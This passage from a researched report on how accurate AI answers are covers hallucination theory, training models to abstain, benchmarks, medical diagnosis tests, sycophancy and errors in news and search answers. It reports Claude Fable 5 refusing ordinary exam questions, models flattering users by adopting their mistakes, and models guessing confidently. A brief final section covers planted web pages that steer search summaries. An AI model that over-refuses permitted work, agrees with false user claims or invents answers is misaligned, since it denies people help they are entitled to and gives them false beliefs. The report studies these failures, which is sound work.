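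Some theorists do require breadth. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas on generators that learn a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from examples. For many classes of language, a generator that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) ranks collections of languages by the rate of errors they require. Some collections can be generated with a finite number of errors, others only if errors continue indefinitely at some rate, and a few cannot be generated whatever the error rate. These results apply to producing a wide variety of new strings. Nadia wants one date, and a system that gives her the right one, or indicates that it has none, doesn't need to be able to produce every other true sentence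 about Leonardo.

Other arguments start from questions that no system can answer. Decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key may take more computation than anyone has, and some birthdays were never written down. A system therefore can't answer every question correctly, but it can validly reply "I don't know" to these. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that such limits, together with flawed data, guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. This is probably true for practical systems, since none has perfectly accurate confidence. Kalai and Vempala themselves observe that a model that gives every string a positive probability will occasionally hallucinate. But a system can be reliable without being perfect, and its error rate might still fall to one in a thousand even if it can't reach zero.

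*Incentives or Ontology* (2025), the most direct attack on Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It claims that transformers have no uncertainty, self-knowledge or representation of the world, so better incentives could not make them admit ignorance. It argues that only a component added outside the network could eliminate hallucinations, and says that an earlier paper by the same researchers demonstrated this with what they call a licensing oracle.

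To abstain, a model needs only some internal signal that is usually stronger when its answer is right, and training can strengthen such a signal. This doesn't depend on the hard question of whether a transformer has self-knowledge in any rich sense. The need for outside components doesn't count against AI as a source of truth either, because many products already have them, such as web search. The general theorem still applies to a system with search, but a system that can find the right date on a page will misclassify fewer dates, so its minimum error rate falls too. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a made-up answer over "I don't know".

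So the theorems show that pre-training alone will not produce a system that declines to answer when it should. Experiments are needed to find out whether later training can. The theorems set no general limit on how accurate a complete system can be on the questions it does answer.

### Training models to abstain

These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's responses and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The simplest scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues in which a three-way reward like this reduced hallucinations by 19.1%. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in this scheme. Early in training, when most of a model's answers are wrong, "I don't know" is usually the best-scoring response available.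 The model may then settle on it for a question, and once all its responses to that question are the same, it has no differences in score to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found with several models that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between correct answers and hallucinations. However, each setting fixes a single level of caution.

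Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the more flexible rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They varied the threshold t during training, stated it in each prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for each error. The rule failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when t was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

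They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence with each answer and used a separate rule to withhold answers below the threshold. In one version, the reward for an answer with stated confidence p is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. When the true chance of being correct is q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it.

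Wu and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 100 very hard ones. It solved about 40% of them, compared with 68% for GPT-5, but it was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. When one of its correct answers was compared with one of its incorrect answers, both chosen at random, the small model had assigned higher confidence to the correct one about 90% of the time, compared with about 71% for GPT-5. This is evidence against the claim that transformers contain no usable signal of their own errors.

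The skill carried over only partly to facts. On SimpleQA, the same model answered just 6% of questions correctly. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, it assigned higher confidence to the correct one 70% of the time, up from 56% before the training, while GPT-5 did so 84% of the time. The model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a calibration error of about 0.45, where zero is perfect. Wu and colleagues stress this similarity, but Gemini is a low standard here, since GPT-5's error was 0.10.

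In October 2026, a method that states the threshold in the prompt finally worked. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the earlier failure to a division step in the usual training procedure. That procedure samples several responses to a question, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by how widely the group's rewards vary. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect as losing 1. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model had little chance to learn what the threshold meant. He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%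 and would otherwise outweigh everything else.

With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This is an improvement, though accuracy at the highest threshold was still below the 90% requested.

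Results also differed widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, solved only 27% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer them all, but its accuracy met every threshold tested when it could abstain. On a revised version of SimpleQA, it got 8% right when it had to answer everything, and its accuracy fell short of the thresholds by an average of 37 percentage points when it could abstain. The shortfall was the same after ordinary training, which didn't reward abstaining. The new training improved the model's overall score on these questions because the model declined more of them, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate than before.

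He and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model can solve some problems and not others, so its confidence can help distinguish them, whereas on SimpleQA it often lacks the fact it needs. If so, models that have learned more facts should also be easier to train to abstain. GPT-5's better separation of right from wrong answers on SimpleQA is consistent with this. For a small model asked about a village priest of the 1740s, though, training to abstain would mainly reduce the number of false answers, and would give a reader little more reason to believe the answers that remained.

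## How accurate are current systems when tested alone?

The models in those training experiments were small, and the best commercial models have learned far more facts. Testers measure how often the commercial models are right by asking them clear questions with known answers, with no human user involved. The results are evidence about reliability in principle, though they depend a good deal on how testers count wrong answers and refusals.

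### Two ways to count errors

Suppose two models each get the same 100 questions. The first gets 70 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. The second answers everything, with 75 right and 25 wrong. The second model is more accurate over all the questions, at 75% against 70%. But 10 of the first model's 80 answers are wrong, an error rate of 12.5%, which is half the second model's 25%.

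Someone who believes every answer gets five more true beliefs and 15 more false ones from the second model. The relevant measure for process reliabilism is the error rate among answers given, because the user forms no new belief when the model declines to answer. Accuracy over all questions shows how often asking is useful. Many published results include only accuracy, which rewards guessing.

### Facts recalled from memory

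*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports enough to work out both figures. It measures how well models recall facts in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each model gets an accuracy score and a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the net score.

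Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads on both measures, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, and declines or gives a partly correct answer on the remaining 9. Of the answers it gives, 12% to 13% are wrong, depending on how many of those 9 are partial answers.

The best results were much worse a year earlier. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version of the test in *AA-Omniscience*, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three leading models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

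The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly correct and declined answers. It includes every wrong answer, even one that the model learned from a false source. The table shows the different measures for the two imaginary models and these three real ones, with partly correct answers counted as declined.

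| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First imaginary model | 70 | 10 | 20 | 12.5% | 33% |
| Second imaginary model | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer than a third as many wrong answers as Grok 4, even though its questions were harder. Its hallucination rate is only slightly lower, but that rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and Fable 5.2 has far fewer of those. When it doesn't have the answer, it still guesses more often than not.

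A user who sees only a model's hallucination rate can also badly overrate the model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If it answers 5 questions in 100 correctly and 8% of the other 95 incorrectly (about 7.6), then roughly 60% of the answers it gives are false.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, so they get at most 4 questions in 100 wrong, whatever their accuracy. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. If a Gemini model got 60% right, fewer than 3% of the answers it gave would be wrong. If it got 40% right, just under 6% would be wrong. At either level, someone who believed every answer would be wrong much less often than with Fable 5.2, but would also get an answer much less often.

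This is also evidence on whether a model trained to predict text can learn when to decline. When the Gemini models did not give a correct answer, they gave a wrong one only about one time in 25. The small models tested by Wu and colleagues and by He and colleagues did far worse on factual questions, so their failures are weak evidence of what a large model can learn.

### Exams for experts

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, with definite answers that a grader can check. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% with tools. The score is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong if it answered every question, and a smaller share if it declined some. The score doesn't show how many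 questions the model could have answered without tools.

Refusals can distort such scores. Claude Fable's safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity sometimes lead it to refuse ordinary exam questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%, then the highest result on record. If it answered all the other questions, it got 58% of them right.

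The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When the testing company Vals AI let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions Fable 5 refused, the pair scored 93%, the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 56% and ranked 94th. Together, these scores set a minimum for the accuracy of Fable 5's own answers. Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions, all of which Fable 5 had refused, so Fable 5 answered at most 62%. Since it got 56% right, at least 89% of its own answers were correct.

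A refusal of this kind inconveniences users but doesn't give them a false belief. Unlike "I don't know", it doesn't indicate whether the model has the answer. A score that combines two models is misleading unless the product people use also combines them. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Claude Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback", so the 79% may also include some answers from a second model.

These exams show that the best systems can beat most people on difficult questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. A non-expert would usually have done better to accept the model's answer than to look the question up. That comparison holds for questions that have one agreed answer and that an examiner has already worded precisely.

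### Answers based on documents

Users often give a system a document, such as a contract or a medical record, or the system searches for one. Even a system that has learned few falsehoods can then answer wrongly, because it may miss the relevant passage, misread it, or add a detail that is not there. Graders therefore check the answer against the document as well as a list of expected points.

One such test uses 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey, spread over 24 areas of practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three automated or human judges assess each piece of work, and work with one material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every requirement. This is much stricter than counting the share of true statements. Suppose a memo contains 50 statements, each with a 99% chance of being faithful to the documents. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50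 are faithful is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. About two in five such memos would therefore contain an error, even though a lawyer who relied on a single statement would rarely go wrong.

Real clinical records are harder for models to work with than exam questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, an evaluation that tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on clinical data in nine languages. The tasks ranged from deciding which patients need care first to preparing bills. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resembled everyday clinical paperwork. Newer models may do better, but this finding is a reason not to assume that a model with a high exam score will read a patient's notes correctly.

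### Diagnosing patients

A widely reported medical test in 2026 compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. Microsoft announced the results on 22 October in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), together with a paper in *Science*. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors discussing a case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the current favourite. The remaining two watch the cost and check the others' work for inconsistencies.

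*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test works in an earlier version of the study. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A second model, which has the full case, reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, the model makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of the model's responses and objected to eight, none of which gave the diagnosis away.

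A third model grades the final diagnosis on a scale of one to five. A four or five counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues checked this grader against doctors on 112 diagnoses and found five disagreements. In four of them, the doctors thought the grader had been too strict, so grading errors probably lowered the scores slightly.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the October results, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases. Doctors found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

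Most of this advantage comes from the underlying model. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-5 alone correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the journal's 304 cases, and the panel of simulated doctors raised this to 83.2%, or about 13 more cases. The panel made a larger difference to the estimated cost of tests and visits, reducing it from $8,409 per patient to $5,430. When given a budget, the system spent $2,241 and still got 80.9% right, while the doctors with references spent $4,725.

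One case shows how the panel can help. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests for them and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The researchers found other cases in which a model working alone stuck to its first explanation.

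The doctors in the comparison were mainly generalists working alone, who in practice would refer many such patients to a specialist. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard to diagnose, so their score of 36% does not mean that generalists misdiagnose most of their patients. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap on those is 33 points instead of 47. As EconoTimes points out, simulated cases can't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

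MAI-DxO must give a diagnosis in every case, so its accuracy and error rate add up to 100%. It misdiagnosed 17% of the journal's cases. The published scores don't show whether it was less confident in its wrong diagnoses, which a doctor would want to know before accepting one.

Models may also be at their best when naming the final diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who scored models on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Someone who has just fallen ill can report only a few symptoms, so a careful system could often give only a list of possibilities.

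### General models and clinical tools

Many doctors rely on products designed for medicine for medical questions and research, the physician Fabio Dennstädt notes in *Medicine*. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vishwanath and colleagues compared two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on several medical benchmarks, according to Dennstädt and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

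The result set off a heated debate. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the study as contested and considers how such tools affect patients the more critical question. Both clinical tools are also built around language models, so the general products may have done better partly because they contained stronger models at the time. If so, a company could reverse the result by putting a stronger model in its tool.

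Still, the finding agrees with earlier evidence. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt, a method that involves giving a general model well-chosen examples, having it write out its reasoning, and combining its answers to reordered versions of each multiple-choice question. Without further medical training, the model matched or beat models trained specifically for medicine. A medical label on a product is therefore weak evidence that its answers are more often true. A clinical tool may have other advantages, such as references doctors can open and read, but a benchmark that grades only the answer doesn't measure them.

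### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

If a test's questions and answers were in the model's training text, a high score on any of these tests may reflect memory of the test itself. Memory isn't always a fault, since a test of factual recall is meant to measure what the model has stored. But a model that learned the answer to a published question may know nothing about closely related questions, in which case its score overstates its local reliability.

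To check for leaks, Artificial Analysis kept some of its questions private. Models that had learned the public questions should have scored higher on those. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, and the models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.991. Leaks therefore did not raise scores in general. But an average could hide a small advantage for one model, and later models may still be trained on the public questions.

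Nori and colleagues used dates instead. They set aside the 56 newest of their 304 cases. The journal had published many of these 56 after the tested models' training text ended. This protection is temporary because newer models are trained on later text. Claude Opus 5's training text runs to May 2026, so the training text of a model from that generation could include all 304 cases. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, avoids this by continually collecting new problems from competitions.

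Answer keys can also be wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, the benchmark Kalai and colleagues used to compare o4-mini with GPT-5-mini. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found incorrect answers in SimpleQA's key and too many questions of some kinds, and replaced the benchmark with a revised set of 1,000 questions.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer. A model that is right 40% of the time then scores 38%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A model that is right 98% of the time scores about 93%. Its measured error rate is about 7%, more than three times its true rate of 2%, and most of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A model that gave only correct answers would score 95%, so a higher score would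 probably mean that the model had learned the mistakes in the key.

### Which questions get into a test

Testers often choose questions because models get them wrong. Leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, got fewer than half of the questions in SimpleQA right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that began with questions many users were interested in, then kept only those that were still hard for models. When Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark in 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

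A benchmark score can therefore be much lower than a model's accuracy on the questions people ask. For example, a model might correctly answer 950 of 1,000 questions from ordinary users. If testers discard 800 questions that every model gets right, the model is left with 150 correct answers out of 200, and its published accuracy is 75% instead of 95%. Choosing hard questions is a sensible way to tell good models apart, but the resulting score does not estimate how often a typical user gets a true answer.

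Other choices make the tests easier than real use. The FACTS test of recall includes only facts that stay the same or that the question ties to a date, such as who was president of the United States in 1995. It leaves out questions like what this year's tax allowance is. Every answer must also appear in Wikipedia, which excludes many obscure subjects. SimpleQA uses short questions with short answers because these are easy to grade. Its makers left open whether models that do well on them also make fewer mistakes in long replies with dozens of claims. The drop in accuracy when one prompt contains several requests suggests that performance on short questions and in long replies can differ a lot.

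### Weak subjects and languages

It is harder to say which subjects models are weakest in. Artificial Analysis publishes scores for each of its six domains, but it adjusts them relative to the best model in each domain. Readers can use them to choose a model for law, but not to tell whether models are worse at law than at health. Even unadjusted scores would depend on how hard the testers had made the questions in each domain.

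Accuracy varies more clearly with the kind of task. Models do better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing possible ones, and better on curated exam questions than on real clinical paperwork. Braslavski and colleagues also found that models do worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

There is less evidence about accuracy in languages other than English, because SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam are in English. BRIDGE covers nine languages, but only for medicine. Models are most likely to be weak in languages with little text online. A question in such a language about a local official or a regional law combines two of the conditions under which models do worst, and none of the headline scores measure how often models answer such questions correctly.

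## What makes answers less accurate in everyday use?

Benchmark questions are usually clear and complete, and they don't include the asker's opinion. But Nadia might type "Leonardo's portrait, what year?" or "The Mona Lisa is from the 1480s, isn't it?", perhaps twenty messages into a conversation about a trip to Paris. She might also be using a free product that has just fetched a page from a tourist site. Any of these differences can make the answer less accurate than test scores suggest, and better models have reduced some of these problems more than others.

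### Vague questions and false premises

Leonardo painted several portraits, so a question about the date of "Leonardo's portrait" has several correct answers. A chatbot can ask which portrait Nadia means, or it can pick one and give its date. If she means the Mona Lisa and the chatbot gives the correct date for *Lady with an Ermine* without naming the painting, she will form a false belief about the Mona Lisa.

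Missing details matter more in medicine. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 32% for context awareness, which includes asking for details the user has left out. Chatbots may do better on context awareness, because a search summary is poorly suited to asking follow-up questions.

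A question can also contain a false assumption. "Which pope commissioned the Mona Lisa?" assumes that a pope did, so any name given in reply is wrong. People usually accept a question's assumptions when they answer it, and a model trained on their text is likely to do the same. Better models do this less often but still do it, as Giordano and Razniewski's test with invented subjects showed. Wording may also affect accuracy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) proposes a way to measure how a model's answers change with the certainty expressed in a prompt, as when a user writes "given that" instead of "could it be that".

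Models can also reject a true premise. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Portuguese journalists asked Google's Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion.

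### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training on people's preferences can produce it even if no developer wants it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people quite often prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, and the language model learns to agree more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this last step.

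A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical description of this training,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(bonus/β)

The bonus is the extra reward for agreeing, and β is a number that developers choose. A higher β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and people who compare an endorsement with a correction choose the endorsement 55% of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, this preference gives a bonus of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the model now endorses the mistake about 65% of the time.

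In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions this episode and a training reward designed specifically to reduce sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more preferences can't solve the problem, because the preferences are biased. That may be right, but a separate reward for correcting users' mistakes would add information that the preferences lack.

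Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real Chinese searches. It tested three Chinese models in six settings, each model with and without written reasoning. One version of the prompt added "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No". When the stated belief was wrong, accuracy fell in five of the six settings, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

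Individual answers changed more than these totals show. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "Uncertain". Its overall accuracy fell by 5.2 points at most, so many other answers must have become correct even though the user had endorsed the wrong answer. Some of the changes in both directions may therefore be due to chance or the longer prompt.

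Written reasoning did not reliably prevent sycophancy. With reasoning, Alibaba's model Qwen changed 56% of its uncertain answers to the user's wrong one, more than without it. Liu and colleagues also told the models to judge the facts independently, which raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not help DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports similar tests of newer American models, using multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the user always suggested an answer different from the model's own, and the suggestion was correct half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the prompt attributed it to a source presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 is therefore much less likely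 to repeat a user's mistake, but less likely to accept a well-supported correction.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that training for approval does not fully explain sycophancy. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. They also found that removing 1,000 particular weights from each of two small models reduced sycophancy but made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. On this view, models need to be able to revise their answers when they get new information, and sycophancy results from relying too much on the user's opinion. Training for approval could still cause that overreliance, since a habit learned that way might persist even when the user cannot see the answer.

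The risk also depends on the question. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Anagnostidis and Bulian showing that models resist false suggestions better on questions they usually get right. If Nadia suggests the wrong date for the Mona Lisa, a good model will probably correct her. It is more likely to agree with the family historian who suggests the wrong village priest.

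### Long conversations

A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so an earlier mistake becomes part of the input for later answers. If the chatbot has wrongly agreed that the Mona Lisa is from the 1480s, and Nadia then asks what else Leonardo was working on at the time, it may accurately describe his work in the 1480s, which is the wrong decade.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which a simulated user objects to a model's answer. Models often accepted false suggestions, and their errors grew over the following turns. According to *SWAYed by False Premises*, Fanous and colleagues found that objections with a citation were the most effective.

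*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested how three models responded when a user expressed a wrong opinion, either in a single message or over several rounds. All three agreed with the user more often when the opinion was expressed over several rounds. The comparison included only questions that a model had answered correctly twice, the second time with the answer options swapped, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

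These experiments used short exchanges and deliberate pressure, so they are weaker evidence about a friendly conversation of a hundred messages in which nobody objects. Accuracy may still fall in such a conversation for other reasons, as it did in the earlier test where one prompt contained several requests for facts.

### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is one of the largest studies of chatbot products, rather than models tested alone. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that had come from audiences. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added opinions that were not in their sources.

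They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as missing sources or links to pages that did not support the answer. It affected 31% of answers, some of which could still have been entirely true. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, far more than the other products, but all four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22%.

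The 20% is a share of answers, not of statements. If every answer made ten statements, and one was false in each of those answers, only 2% of all the statements would be false, not counting errors that journalists rated as less than significant. A person who remembered only the main point of each answer could have fewer false beliefs than the 20% suggests, or more if the errors usually affected the main point.

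Two features of the study may have made the products look worse. Journalists began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own organisation's material. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have increased the sourcing faults. The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences and want stricter rules for AI companies.

Results varied widely between questions. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant faults, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll kept changing, and chatbots often combined articles published on different days.

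Outdated information was one of the most common problems. When asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis in at least one test, although Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Newer models are trained on more recent text, but that text always ends before the day of the question. Search can fill the gap only if it returns a current page and the model gives that page more weight than its training text.

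Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, and no comparable grading of 2026 products seems to have appeared. The 45% describes products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best models.

### Do cited pages support search summaries?

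*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports on 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 14% of them, but for 65% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

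The share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the software did not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5%. Weather forecasts also counted against Google when the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it.

Two other audits found much weaker support. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews with questions from SimpleQA, and Agnoli and colleagues used the physicians' questions from HealthBench.

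| Audit | Questions | Claims supported by cited pages | Result on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, spring 2026 | 89% | Not measured |
| Oumi | SimpleQA, early 2026 | 67% | 91% of overviews gave the right answer |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | About 57% | 22% made an error that physicians had warned of |

Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. Half of the trending searches were about sport, whereas the health questions had a median length of 31 words, much longer than a usual search. Subject alone does not explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found 95% support for claims about health. They also used a more lenient method, in which a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it, and Oumi used only the passages that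 Google had linked to. The 57% figure is also uncertain. The checking software judged claims more strictly than people did, and after correcting for this, the researchers put the figure between 45% and 69%.

OpenAI made SimpleQA difficult on purpose, so Oumi's 91% accuracy figure does not mean that 9% of ordinary searches produce a wrong answer. Google objected that the test's questions are unlike real searches and that some answers in its key are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. Oumi sells tools for checking AI output, so it has a commercial interest in finding unsupported claims.

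When Google moved its AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of right answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the right answers became harder for readers to confirm. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the right answers before the change and 56% after it.

Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that an answer's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it. Overviews with no citations scored about as well on the physicians' criteria as those with citations. Google's model may write much of an answer from its parameters and then find pages to go with it, although the study could not test this. A parent who asked about a child's bumped head was told to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that advice. A link next to a claim is therefore weak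 evidence that the claim is true unless the reader opens the link.

The 22% in the table covers only the 2,065 questions for which physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, so it isn't an overall error rate either. Those errors appeared in about 13% of all the overviews examined, and some of the others may have contained errors that the physicians hadn't listed. Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving out something important, which can mislead a reader even when every sentence is true.

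### Poor and planted pages

A summary can match its sources and still be false if the sources are false. Anyone who wants chatbots to repeat a claim can publish web pages for search software to find. This should be easiest on obscure subjects, where a few planted pages may be most of what a search returns. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that self-published blog posts can manipulate Google's AI Overviews, and that a BBC podcast host did so.

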